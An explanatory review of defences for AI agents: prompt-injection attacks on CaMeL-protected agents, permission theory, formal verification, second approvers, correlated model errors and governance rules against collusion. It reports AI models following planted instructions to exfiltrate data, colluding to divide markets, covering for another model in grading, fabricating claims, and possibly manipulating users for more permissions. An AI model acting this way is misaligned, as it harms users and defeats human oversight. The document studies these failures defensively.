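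In both failures, the user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data came from can prevent this only by blocking the task, because the user has chosen to let the file determine the payment. A cap on the payment would still limit the loss.

The separation can also fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up a coordinating agent, a database agent and a messaging agent, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL. They asked the coordinator to send a colleague a summary of job applications, and planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator handled the planted text as data. But the coordinator then included it in a request to the messaging agent, which treated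 the whole request as an instruction and emailed the details to that address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The fix reduced the number of completed tasks, but only modestly for the strongest models. These tests ran without policy checks, so they leave out the drawback that Garby and colleagues measured. The 0.2% figure may also understate the original weakness, because an attacker who knows about it can design attacks to exploit it.

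### When permissions combine

Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. If one agent can approve payments and another can make them, together they may be able to do what neither could alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) therefore proposes looking at what an agent could do in combination with every other agent it can influence.

The theory starts with a map of the company as a tree. The whole company is at the top, with divisions, departments and individual resources such as files and accounts below it. Parisel defines the blast radius of two actions on different resources as

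d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with their sensitivity. The whole company has depth 0. In Parisel's invented company, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, which has depth 1. If an agent can use a sensitive resource in each, with F = 1.75, then d = 1.75/8, or about 0.22. Two such resources within Finance give about 0.05, while one in Operations and one in Legal, which belongs to a different division, give 0.875.

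The next step is to draw an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The arrow counts only if the largest d between their relevant actions reaches a threshold that the company has chosen. An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows. The company satisfies least autonomy if:

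- no two actions within any agent's effective autonomy have a blast radius above a chosen budget
- the company has explicitly authorised every arrow
- the arrows don't connect an agent that controls approvals with one that needs them, or connect parts of the company that should stay separate.

In the invented company, the budget is 0.5. One agent can write audit evidence and read legal records, which gives it a blast radius of 0.875, so it fails the test even though it has no contact with any other agent.

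This definition of blast radius measures how far apart two resources are in the organisation, not how much harm someone could do with them. The formula ignores amounts of money, so full access to the $2,000,000 account and a $5,000 token for the same account could get the same score. Two actions on one resource score zero, even if one reads a file and the other destroys it. Parisel acknowledges that the measure does not capture severity. The theory could help a company find combinations of permissions worth examining, but the company would still have to estimate possible losses separately. The theory's only demonstration so far is on the invented company.

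Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for Apollo Research, recommend controlling an AI system's deployment context (its job and surroundings) and affordances (the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world), as well as its permissions (its authorisation to use those affordances). For the invoice agent, a connection to the bank is an affordance, and authority to spend $5,000 through it is a permission.

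A company would first ask whether the context is high-stakes, as it would be in a power station or an army, and whether a failure could spread to other systems. It would then ask whether the task needs each affordance at all. It would list everything the AI system could do with the affordances it keeps, and use permissions to rule out as many harmful uses as it can. Stix and colleagues favour these controls because a company can apply them now, even though no one knows much about what future models will be able or inclined to do.

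However, they expect organisations to face commercial and strategic pressure to give AI systems more access and less supervision. They also warn that advanced AI systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions. A token system offers little protection against this, because its security depends on whoever issues the tokens.

### Can a proof hold against any attacker?

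Peterson and colleagues claim that their approach works however intelligent the agent is. This claim applies best to formal verification, a mathematical proof that software or hardware has a stated property under stated assumptions. Their best example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. A kernel is the core software that controls which programs can use which parts of a computer's memory and which devices. In seL4, a program can use a part of memory or a device only if it holds a capability for it.

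The proofs show that the kernel's code meets its specification, and that a kernel meeting this specification stops programs from reading or changing one another's data unless their capabilities allow it. Roughly, if the proofs' assumptions are true, this property holds for every program and every sequence of requests the program could make. That includes sequences no tester thought of, so the result doesn't depend on how intelligent the attacker is.

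seL4 has also withstood an exercise in which experts tried to break into it, and Peterson and colleagues report that no other software had done so. This is weaker evidence than a proof about the code, because other experts might have succeeded. But it is useful in a different way, because real attacks also test the assumptions.

Some of those assumptions concern hardware. The proofs rely on a mathematical model of the processor, and Peterson and colleagues point out that real processors may not match it. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of flaws that let programs on many common processors infer protected data from how long operations took. A proof whose model omits timing cannot rule out such leaks. A more capable attacker would be better at finding these mismatches between model and processor.

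The specification may also be wrong or incomplete. If the specification for a payment system caps each payment but not the total, an agent can empty the account even when a proof shows that the software implements the specification correctly. A proof about the kernel also doesn't cover the payment software running on it, which may have its own faults.

People decide who receives capabilities. seL4 can stop a program from using a capability it doesn't have, but an attacker might still persuade an administrator by email to grant it. A more intelligent attacker may well be better at this kind of persuasion.

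Randori shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Garby and colleagues used a computer to check proofs about the software that runs the agent, and the guarantees hold even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. The proofs assume that the developer has labelled the data sources correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool. The two successful attacks did not contradict any theorem, because the plan had approved the file's contents and the guarantee does not cover data that a plan approves.

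The claim is correct for the property the proof covers, provided the proof's assumptions hold, but not for a whole organisation. The proof is still valuable because AI systems are getting better at finding faults in software, and it can eliminate whole classes of them in the most important component. Defenders can then concentrate on the hardware, the specification and the people who grant access.

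### The cost of changing

Peterson and colleagues think most of the techniques for building largely secure computer systems have existed since the 1960s and 1970s. But the world has built trillions of dollars' worth of software on insecure foundations, and replacing it all would be extremely expensive.

Companies also have reasons to wait. A small company can spend its money on its product because attackers prefer larger targets. By the time it becomes a target, it can afford to manage its security problems without fixing their cause. Peterson and colleagues expect that even a disastrous attack would mostly lead to more spending on familiar methods, because organisations regard those as best practice and newer ones as experimental.

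They suggest growing secure systems inside existing ones. For example, seL4 can run Linux, an ordinary operating system, as one of its programs, so a company can keep its old software while it moves the most sensitive parts out. They compare this to building codes that require owners to strengthen a building against earthquakes when they renovate it. When they wrote, however, industry had not widely adopted any such project.

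This objection is strong against any plan that needs verified software everywhere, but much weaker against capped payment tokens, which a company could introduce in one system. CaMeL's policy checks fall in between. They don't require rebuilding an operating system, but a company whose agent completes 66 tasks without the checks and 36 with them will be tempted to turn them off.

Until recently, formal verification took an enormous amount of work, and few engineers could do it. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) expect that AI systems that write code could make it practical for much more software.

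### How experts rank these defences

Gekker and colleagues also asked experts which areas of AI security deserve the most effort. After five initial interviews, they held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society rated possible projects for importance. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and researchers counted the existing efforts in each area. They then calculated cost-effectiveness as

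average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

Permission frameworks for AI agents ranked third for importance (46.0), behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI (46.9) and the sharing of threat intelligence (46.75). Formal verification ranked ninth (35.2), or tenth before the researchers merged two related projects. Permission frameworks and formal verification both scored only 0.03 for cost-effectiveness. The highest cost-effectiveness score was 2.29, for a public collection of security resources that scored only 8.75 for importance. A low cost-effectiveness score isn't necessarily a reason to stop a project, because it can mean that the project is difficult or that others are already working on it.

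The exact ranks mean little. Experts used a five-point scale, but the researchers counted the top rating as 100 and the next as 10, so a few top ratings could change a project's position. Permission frameworks received 14 ratings with a standard deviation of 45.7, which gives a standard error of about 12, larger than the gap between the average scores for permission frameworks and formal verification. But the results suggest that these experts considered both more important than most of the 68 projects they rated.

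Some authors could also profit from the recommendations. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing and auditing to AI companies and governments, and two of those three co-founded it and own shares. Another co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing AI agents. According to the paper's disclosure, its recommendations on permission frameworks and formal verification could expand Watertight AI's market. The ratings came from the workshop, but Irregular's researchers helped design the method. RAND, the research institute where several other authors work, had reviewers with no financial interest in the outcome check specifically for bias.

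Gekker and colleagues expect that people who have to approve large numbers of actions they did not initiate will get tired and start approving them automatically. This risk applies to the invoice agent. To pay out $2,000,000 with tokens capped at $5,000, a reviewer would have to issue at least 400 tokens, which would take more than 13 hours at two minutes each. If the reviewer approves them all without looking, the company could again lose the whole $2,000,000.

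Gekker and colleagues recommend designing approval requests so that the reviewer can quickly see the riskiest part of an action. They also suggest letting an agent go ahead provisionally and undoing its work if the reviewer objects. That could suit edits to a document, but payments are often hard to reverse. Gekker and colleagues advise against relying on a second AI agent as the reviewer, because the two agents may fail in the same cases.

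## When does a second approver add protection?

A company can require a second approval for payments because one tired reviewer might approve a harmful payment without looking. Security engineers call this separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive action so that no single actor can complete it. A second approver helps only if they would catch some of what the first one misses, which is doubtful when both are AI models.

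### Versions of the rule

Banks have long divided sensitive tasks between employees. One may enter a large payment that only another can release, and two may each know half of the combination to a vault. The American armed forces apply a two-person rule to nuclear weapons. To launch a Minuteman missile, two officers have to turn their keys at almost the same moment, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. When two people work on a weapon, each has to know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule is based on the assumption that two people will rarely turn dishonest, or make the same mistake, at the same time.

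In 1987, the computer scientists David Clark and David Wilson based a model of computer security on commercial practice. In it, users can change important data only through certified programs, and the system keeps a list of who may run which program on which data. The list should divide each process among different people, so that the employee who orders goods cannot also record their arrival and authorise the payment. Whoever certifies a program may not run it. Clark and Wilson acknowledged that employees could defeat these controls by conspiring. They suggested choosing the participants at random, so that conspirators could not count on working together.

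*ContextNest* (2026) applies the same idea to documents that AI agents rely on. Nobody may publish a version they wrote, even if they have reviewer rights, and the server enforces this regardless of what the user's software does. But the server can only compare identities, so one person with two accounts would satisfy the rule, as would two copies of one model with different names.

Threshold signatures use mathematics to enforce a quorum. The owner of a signing key divides it into n shares, and any k of them can produce a valid signature, while k − 1 are useless. For k = 2, the key can be the point where a straight line crosses an axis, and each share is another point on the line. One point fits infinitely many lines, but two points determine the line and therefore the key. (In a threshold signature, the holders can sign without ever putting the key together.)

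Suppose the company requires three of five shares, and a thief has a 10% chance of stealing each one. If the thefts are independent, the thief has about a 0.9% chance of getting at least three. If all five holders use the same phone with the same flaw, that chance could be 10%. Requiring several signers also doesn't ensure that they know what they are signing. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange that required several signatures for such transfers. They had altered the web page the signers used so that the transfer looked routine.

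Approvers may also have to agree among themselves when some of them lie. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease studied this in 1982 as a problem about generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger. The loyal generals must all follow the same plan, and if the commander is loyal, that plan must be the commander's. If generals can misreport what others told them, the group needs at least 3f + 1 generals to tolerate f traitors.

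Three generals are too few to tolerate one traitor. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant claims that the commander told him to retreat. Either the commander gave two different orders or the other lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant can't tell which because he receives the same messages in both cases. With a fourth general, each lieutenant can follow the majority of three reports, and a single traitor can no longer make the loyal ones disagree. If the generals sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, they no longer need 3f + 1 generals to tolerate f traitors, because a lieutenant can prove what the commander ordered.

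The Byzantine generals theorem holds however closely the traitors coordinate, but only if there are no more of them than the group is large enough to tolerate. A group of four copies of one AI model can tolerate one traitor, but a planted instruction that makes one copy a traitor will probably do the same to the other three. The theorem also guarantees only that the loyal parties agree, so if they share a mistaken belief, they will agree on the wrong action.

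### The arithmetic of a shared blind spot

Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of bad actions, and an action goes ahead only if all three approve it. If they fail independently, all three will miss only 0.1% of bad actions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose they share a blind spot that covers 5% of bad actions. Each reviewer still misses 10% overall, so each misses a fraction q of the remaining 95%, where

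0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10

This gives q ≈ 0.053. All three miss 0.05 + 0.95q³, or about 5.01%, which is fifty times as many as before.

| Reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% |

The second reviewer still prevents almost half of the misses, but later reviewers add almost nothing. Halving the blind spot would help far more than adding those later reviewers, because three reviewers would then miss only about 2.5%.

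These figures apply to an ordinary mix of bad actions. An attacker who discovers the blind spot will choose actions inside it, and none of the reviewers will catch them.

In this example, the blind spot gives any two reviewers' errors a correlation of 0.47, where 0 means they err independently and 1 means they always err together. This correlation can be compared with measurements of real AI models.

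### How often do AI models make the same mistake?

Gekker and colleagues argue that review by a second AI agent is weaker than review by a second person. Requiring several people to authorise an action works because they know different things and their mistakes are relatively uncorrelated. Agents trained on similar data probably share blind spots, and the same malicious text may fool all of them.

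*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

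This measure doesn't show how often two models are wrong together, and some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In the same paper, Kim and colleagues also used one model to grade the others, which is closer to an approval. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers correct when it would have made the same mistakes.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem. All nine models tested as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that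 more capable models made more similar mistakes.

Results from 2026 point the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. Each model got roughly a third of 1,000 pairs wrong. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, where independent judges with the same error rates would have been wrong together on fewer than one. To express this as a number of independent votes, Kohli uses the formula

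n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and r = 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. However many similar judges the panel adds, it can't exceed 1/r, or about 2.6.

People seem to be more independent than AI models. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth between four and six independent votes on such tasks. However, the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake that most people share could not count as a human error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a larger difference in forecasting, where the errors of three AI models had an average correlation of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, though that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

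The most recent models' errors are not clearly more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were asked to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, higher than in the example with the shared blind spot. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

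None of these tests of exam answers, sentences and responses measures how often two models would approve the same harmful action. That rate can't be calculated from the correlations either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that the correlation between pairs of judges does not determine how often all of them are wrong together. To measure the rate, a company has to give its reviewers a set of known bad actions and count the ones they all approve.

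How the company combines the reviewers' verdicts also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly and the best single model answered 90.5% correctly, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. If any reviewer can block an action, one that sees a problem can stop the action even when the majority would have approved it. But any reviewer's false alarm also blocks a legitimate action, which may be acceptable for deleting a database but not for every email.

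### Separating duties around one AI agent

The second approver doesn't have to be a person or an AI model. In Jing (2026), *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, it is ordinary software with fixed rules. The system controls an AI agent that runs commands on a computer, and it divides the work into four roles:

1. A planner drafts an action.
2. A policy gate with 17 rules allows the action, refuses it or asks a person.
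3. An executor checks the approval again and runs the action.
4. An auditor regularly reviews the log.

The agent cannot change the gate, the gate's rules or the log. It can describe an action in a fixed format, such as an operation and a file path, so that the gate doesn't have to interpret a command written in code.

An approval covers the exact contents of the file that will run and works only once. Jing added both conditions after attackers defeated earlier versions in tests. In one test, an attacker got approval for a file and then changed it before it ran. In another, an attacker reused an old approval. When the executor checked the file again just before running it, the system blocked 90.3% of attacks on approved actions, up from 61.3%.

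Jing also tried 117 dangerous commands disguised to get past the rules. Without any defence, 98.3% succeeded. A simple rule-based gate reduced this to 43.6% and the full four-role system to 30.8%. Adding a sandbox, which confines the files that commands can change, reduced it to 7.7%. With the sandbox, the system also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%). The gate had allowed all six, but the sandbox permitted changes in fewer folders than the gate did.

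Much of the protection therefore came from a limit that doesn't depend on judging actions. The exact figure is uncertain because the 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 relevant commands against the real sandbox, 5 (7.6%) took effect, but the simulation had predicted none of them. One command deleted a file outside the permitted folder because the file was on a different drive.

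For comparison, Jing told three AI models to seek approval before any dangerous action and gave them similar attacks. Claude Opus 5 let through 89.8% of the attacks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. But Jing counted every request for approval as if the agent had granted it itself, so a model that always stopped to ask a person would have failed every time. The same rule applied to the gate's requests, so an attentive human approver might improve both sets of results.

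Jing, an independent researcher, designed both the system and its tests, and nobody has yet repeated the tests. The log also lost 31% of the records when eight programs wrote to it at once, until Jing made them write one at a time. An auditor who reads an incomplete log may approve conduct that was never recorded.

### When the approver joins in

Jing's tests leave out collusion, in which actors meant to check one another cooperate to defeat the check. Separation of duties bars people from approving their own requests, but Jing cites a warning that AI agents might effectively approve their own by routing them through one another.

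In the economist Jean Tirole's 1986 model of collusion, a principal hires a supervisor to observe an agent. The supervisor sometimes obtains evidence that the agent would like to hide, for example that a job was easier than the agent claimed. The agent can pay the supervisor to suppress it. If hiding the evidence is worth $10,000 to the agent, the agent will pay up to $10,000. The principal must therefore offer the supervisor at least that much for the evidence, or reduce what the agent can gain by hiding it. The possibility of collusion makes supervision more expensive even if the principal prevents it.

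Collusion is a serious objection to relying on an inexpensive second approver with the same interests as the first. The principal can respond by changing how much the approvers gain from colluding. But rewards are a poor way to do that with AI models, and two copies of a model might collude without a bribe because they may have the same goals. In Lynch and colleagues' grading experiment, models gave wrong grades to protect another model's refusals even though nobody had offered them anything.

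Reducing the gain from collusion helps whatever the approvers want. For example, the $5,000 cap on a payment token limits what the agent and its approver can take together. Clark and Wilson's random selection of approvers helps if most of them are honest. If 2 of 20 approvers are corrupt and the company picks two at random, the chance that both are corrupt is 2/20 × 1/19, or about 0.5%. If all 20 are copies of one misaligned model, random selection doesn't help because any two the company picks will be misaligned.

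### Can extra guards reduce security?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that this could make the facilities less secure, in three ways:

- Common-mode error: a new guard can cause the whole system to fail, for example by helping thieves. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to do so, the chance that at least one would is about 1% with ten guards and 5% with fifty.
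- Social shirking: guards pay less attention because they expect others to notice a problem.
- Overcompensation: people who feel safer take more risks. A company might give an agent a larger account because two reviewers are watching it.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that these arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. Bunn also raised further possible problems, including that extra guards might feel less like valued members of a team, which interviews suggested had happened at some American nuclear plants.

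*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a guard force to test Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-mode error could make a larger force less secure, and shirking made this worse, but overcompensation didn't make the system backfire. A simulation can show that Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but not how often real guards behave this way.

Sagan's first argument is weaker against a second approver than against a second guard. Each new guard has access that a thief could use, so every hire adds some risk. But if an action needs everyone's approval, a corrupt new approver can't authorise it alone. Adding approvers does raise the risk if any one of them can authorise an action, or if a new reviewer can read confidential files. For example, prompt injection could cause an AI reviewer that reads customer records to leak them.

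Shirking is the greater danger for approvals. Suppose one reviewer working alone misses 10% of bad actions. Two reviewers who otherwise fail independently do worse only if each misses more than about 32%, because 0.32 × 0.32 ≈ 0.10. A second approver can therefore add protection even if both reviewers become considerably less careful. But a reviewer who approves hundreds of requests a day without reading them could easily miss more than 32% of bad actions.

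### What makes approvers independent?

Using models from different families helps less than one might expect. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families among 17 models that answer questions about images. On one test by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation was 0.40 among three Gemini models and 0.42 between leading models from different companies. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from another family shared no fewer errors than one from the same family. The gains in that study came from pairing a model reluctant to commit itself with a more decisive one.

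A company should therefore choose reviewers by their measured errors rather than their brand. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring again whenever a model changes. It also cites research in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if their errors were independent.

Weaker models can still be useful here. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three best models alone (91.5% against 93.3%). The small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so they would block many legitimate actions if given a veto.

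Giving the reviewer different information may help more than using a different model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) discusses AI models that review code written by other models. A reviewer from a different model family may notice different errors, but it can't tell whether the code does what the customer wanted unless it also sees an external specification.

For the invoice agent, the equivalent is the record of what the company ordered and received. If a reviewer reads the same invoice as the agent that proposed the payment, it may believe the same false account number or follow the same hidden instruction. A reviewer that sees only the proposed payment, the purchase order and the supplier register isn't exposed to the hidden text and can notice that the account number is wrong. This works only if the attacker hasn't also altered those records.

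Human reviewers have different information from AI reviewers and make different errors. In the earlier example, two AI reviewers with a shared blind spot both miss 5.3% of bad actions, and adding a third AI reviewer reduces this only to 5.0%. A person who misses 20% of bad actions misses twice as many as each AI reviewer. But if that person replaces the third AI reviewer, and their errors are independent of the AIs' errors, all three reviewers miss only 1.1%. If the person is tired and misses 90%, the figure is 4.7%, hardly better than with the third AI reviewer.

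Besides human review, Gekker and colleagues recommend hardware-enforced limits and formal verification, because neither depends on a reviewer's judgement. For example, a company can connect a records system to the outside world through a device that physically passes data in only one direction. An agent that has fooled every reviewer still can't send data through it the other way. Hardware can have flaws too, as Spectre and Meltdown showed, but they are unlikely to be the same ones that make a language model approve a fraudulent invoice.

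A limit can stop only what its designers could describe in advance. A $5,000 payment limit won't stop a company from paying a $4,200 invoice for work the supplier never did. The company can use limits for everything it can specify and save its human reviewers for cases like that one, so they have fewer requests and more time for each.

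## Can rules and roles keep groups of AI agents in check?

A reviewer who checks one action at a time can miss harm that comes from many actions together. Suppose two rival firms each let an AI agent decide how much to produce. If both agents cut production, customers pay higher prices, but neither decision looks wrong by itself.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that safeguards should cover populations of agents as well as single models. Their main worry is that AGI could first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. In their example, one agent coordinates a financial report, another finds company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses them. Together they can do something that none of them can do alone, so testing each agent separately would not reveal that ability.

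The case for group safeguards holds even if AGI never arrives this way, because agents already work together. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents do business in a controlled market with four layers of defence: the market's own rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, live monitoring, and outside institutions such as courts and insurers. For example, the market could have circuit breakers like those on a stock exchange, which slow or stop trading when activity rises abnormally.

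*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) distinguishes markets by how much can pass between them and the ordinary economy, and suggests that high-risk sectors might first test agents in a sealed market. A sealed market is safer but not very useful. Tomašev and colleagues prefer a partly open market with checks wherever it connects to the ordinary economy, though they acknowledge that agents could overwhelm or manipulate the human checkers. They also say that many of their measures still need developing.

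A month later, a group of Italian researchers responded with two papers that share the title *Institutional AI*. One sets out a theory and the other tests it.

### How a governance graph works

The theory comes from Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*. They propose a governance graph, which is a map of the standings an agent can have and the ways it can move between them. It resembles a system of driving licences, in which a driver can collect penalty points, lose the licence and later get it back. The graph works as follows:

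1. **States.** The designers list the possible standings, such as active, warned, fined and suspended. Each state determines which actions the agent may take.
2. **Transitions.** The designers also list the permitted moves between states and the evidence that triggers each one. If the graph has no arrow from active to suspended, nobody can suspend an agent without warning it first.
3. **Monitoring.** A program called the Oracle compares public records, such as prices and messages, with the rules and looks for violations.
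4. **Sanctions.** Another program, the Controller, moves the agent to its new state and applies the penalty. It records this in a log that allows additions but no changes.
5. **Restoration.** The agent can return to good standing by waiting out its penalty or by behaving well for long enough.

All this goes into a public file called the manifest. Its rules follow a grammar that the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom published in 1995. A complete rule specifies who must or must not do what, under which conditions, and what happens if they break it (the "or else"). Pierucci and colleagues point out that a prompt telling an agent not to collude usually lacks the "or else".

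A graph with two states, active and suspended, needs only about three settings. But the penalty for a slip is then as severe as the penalty for a cartel, and an aggressive agent might decide that breaking the rules is worth an occasional suspension. Four states allow more proportionate penalties but need at least 18 settings, which are harder to choose well.

Pierucci and colleagues also claim that the graph makes large groups easier to check. Among 1,000 agents there are 499,500 pairs that might misbehave together. The designers need to check the graph only once, however many agents use it, and then monitor 1,000 standings. This reduces the work only if the Oracle can recognise joint misconduct. If it looked at each agent separately, it would miss the collusion between the two firms in the example above.

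### Price collusion under three sets of rules

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a governance graph in a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and their total output determines the price. The test had two firms and two products, following a 2024 experiment in which Lin and colleagues found that language models divided the market between themselves.

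A simplified example shows why firms might divide a market between them. Suppose each product's price is $100 minus the number of units sold. One firm can make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. If they compete, each makes about 23 units of its cheaper product and 13 of the other. The price of each product is about $63, and each firm earns about $722 a round. If each firm instead makes only its cheaper product, it can sell 30 units at $70 and earn $900, which is about $178 more, while customers pay about $7 more per unit.

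Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for deterring this:

pS ≥ Δπ

where p is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, S is the expected size of the penalty, and Δπ is the gain from colluding. In their experiment, fines started at 35% of a firm's profit for the round, or $315 in the simplified example. Treating each round separately, such a fine deters a firm only if the chance of paying it is at least 56%. At the highest rate, 100% of profit, a 20% chance is enough.

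They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings, three of the same model and three mixed. The prompt told each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The models saw past quantities, prices and profits and kept notes, but could not send each other messages. Each pairing played 15 times under each of three regimes, making 90 runs per regime:

- With no rules, the models saw only the market.
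- With written rules, the prompt also banned collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring.
- With enforced rules, the governance graph applied. The software could warn a firm, fine it or stop it from producing for several rounds. Before every decision, each firm read a notice giving both firms' standing, any penalties of its own and advice on how to recover.

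The researchers scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how much each firm specialised in one product and how much one firm dominated each product, compared with normal competition.

| | No rules | Written rules | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

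Written rules made little difference overall. They reduced the Grok-4 Fast pair's collusion score from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised the GPT-5 Mini pair's from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforced rules reduced the average score in all six pairings, although every run still showed at least mild signs of collusion.

This is good evidence that the enforced regime changed the models' behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the fines did so, because the notices also told firms to "diversify across commodities", which directly lowers the score. Testing the same notices without fines would separate the two effects. The written rules gave the firms no feedback and also told them to choose the quantities that maximised their own profit, so a better prompt might have worked better.

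The score can also miss collusion. In the simplified example, suppose each firm makes 15 units of each product. The price is again $70, the same as when the firms divide the market, and each firm earns $750, more than it would by competing. But the score is 0 because neither firm specialises or dominates a product. The Oracle might detect this collusion, since it also looks for firms whose quantities stay very similar, but the results in the table would not show it. Total profits did fall by 16% under enforced rules, which suggests that customers benefited, though the fines may explain part of the drop.

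Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to stay within fixed thresholds. They chose the fines and other settings partly for how well they reduced severe collusion in trial runs, but then fixed the rules and collected new runs for the comparison. Results might differ in a market with more firms, or with firms that can talk to each other.

The threat of penalties was rarely enough by itself. The software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one of these. By round 25 of one run, a firm controlled by GPT-5 Mini had paid $3,028 in fines and faced a penalty of its entire profit, but it still had no clean rounds to count towards recovery.

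### Dividing roles and information

Agents can also be organised without penalties. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) divides a job so that each agent sees only the information its role requires. The aim is for one agent to notice what another misses, as with the reviewer who sees the purchase order but not the invoice.

The system writes documents. A composer drafts the text, and a checker compares every claim with the sources. If the draft passes, a critic that cannot see the sources scores it out of 100. Anything below 85 goes back to the composer with comments. The critic works without sources because a reader who knows that good evidence exists may not notice that the draft fails to present it. A human reviewer could break a promise not to look at the sources, but the critic has no function for opening them.

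Waites reports that the system completed 327 of 474 tasks. The checker reviewed 733 drafts and classed 381 (52%) as fabricated, meaning at least one claim lacked support in the sources. In the 98 tasks with a full set of scores, the critic's score rose by an average of 25 points from the first scored draft to the last.

In one task, a user asked for a summary of a literature review but supplied only a list of search results. The composer invented themes, and the checker rejected the draft. The composer then asked for clarification, which the checker also rejected. Its next draft listed the papers and scored 28. Its final response, which scored 85, refused to invent a summary and suggested four alternatives. Waites says nobody had instructed the system to refuse and no individual agent had an incentive to. But the paper also explains that the scoring made refusal the best option, which is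 an incentive. The composer had also read material about institutional design, though Waites mentions an earlier refusal by an agent that had not.

These results don't show that dividing the roles made the documents more reliable. There was no control group, such as a single agent doing the same tasks or a critic that could see the sources. The rise in scores is partly a result of the design, because the system keeps revising a draft until the critic gives it at least 85. A checker that chose at random with even odds would also reject about half the drafts, so the nearly even split between accepted and rejected drafts doesn't show real quality control, though Waites argues that it does.

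The 52% figure does not mean that the composer lied in half its drafts, because it includes six cases in which the checker rejected descriptions of the system's own features for lack of proof in the documentation. Some of those features existed. The figure also counts several drafts of the same document separately.

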